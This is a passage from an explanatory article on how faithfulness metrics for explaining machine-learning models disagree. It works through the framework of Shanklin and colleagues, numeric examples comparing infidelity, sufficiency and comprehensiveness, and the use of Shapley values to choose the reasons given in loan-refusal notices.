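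Some researchers test whether metrics can identify obviously bad explanations. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chan, Kong and Liang that compares metrics by how often they rate a faithful explanation above a random one. This is a useful minimum, but a metric could pass and still fail to separate two good methods. Shanklin and colleagues also cite MetaQuantus, a framework for identifying reliable metrics that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023. They cite a 2025 study as well, in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

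Researchers still use the older scores despite these warnings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selected Faithfulness Estimate as well suited to tabular classification. This is the single-pixel correlation from Tomsett and colleagues' study, applied to the columns of a table. Its low alpha on images does not show that it fails on tables, which have far fewer features, each with a fixed meaning.

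### Three choices inside a metric

Unreliable measurement is not the only reason that metrics disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of them test different claims, and they describe each metric by three choices. The evaluator first decides which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original x. An assessment rule ℓ then determines how far each comparison counts in the explanation's favour, and an aggregation rule A combines the results:

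faithfulness = A[ℓ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from the chosen comparisons

They rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these five:

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Small squared error in the forecast drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of one size replaced | Actual drops that track the summed attributions | Correlation |
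| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Large drop | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Small drop | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features kept, for a range of sizes | High score | Average |

Retraining tests such as ROAR do not fit this scheme, because they change the model as well as the input.

The choice of metric can determine the result of a comparison in advance. Sarpong and Commey mention a metric that checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in the output. Any method designed to make them add up passes automatically, even if it doesn't divide the total sensibly among the features.

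Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanation. The model has four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, for features 1 to 4 respectively. Their results also imply the scores when only two features remain:

| Features kept | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
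|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, while the other two metrics use each explanation's top two features.

| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity ↓ | Sufficiency ↓ | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation predicts exactly the effect of removing any one feature, yet its top two features are nearly useless without the others. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone hardly changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19. The numbers in the table are exact, so more careful measurement would not make the metrics agree.

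From cases like this, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour but doesn't specify what the explanation should claim. The evaluator has to choose the claim and justify that choice by how the explanation will be used. This explains well why exact formulas disagree. It does not justify a deletion test that ranks random noise well, because random noise contains no true claim about a model that would suit any purpose. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether some choices, such as the baseline, concern the claim or only how to measure it.

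### Explaining why a bank refused a loan

Their test case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the "principal reasons". Under the rule's official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This favours describing the model over describing the data. If a suppressor in a lender's model was a main reason for a refusal, a notice that left it out would apparently break the rule, even though the suppressor is unrelated to default.

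Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a weighted version of the faithfulness correlation metric.

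They find good reasons for one of its choices, the reference profile. The notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and help them qualify next time. Comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified serves both purposes better. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

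Deciding how to treat interactions is harder. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check it.

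Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree about which notice is best, though Shanklin and colleagues do not apply them to this example. The applicant's log odds are 9.5 above the reference. The table shows how much correcting the factors listed in each notice lowers them, and how much correcting only the other factors does.

| Reasons listed | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|
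| Missed payments, enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit use, missed payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice that Shapley values produce scores better on sufficiency, and the one that tells the applicant about their credit use scores better on comprehensiveness. The second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. But removing factors one at a time can also fail. If the penalty of 4 applied when either the history or the credit use was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and a ranking by individual effects would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of these notices do not settle how to treat interactions, so a lender that uses Shapley values still has to justify how they divide joint effects.
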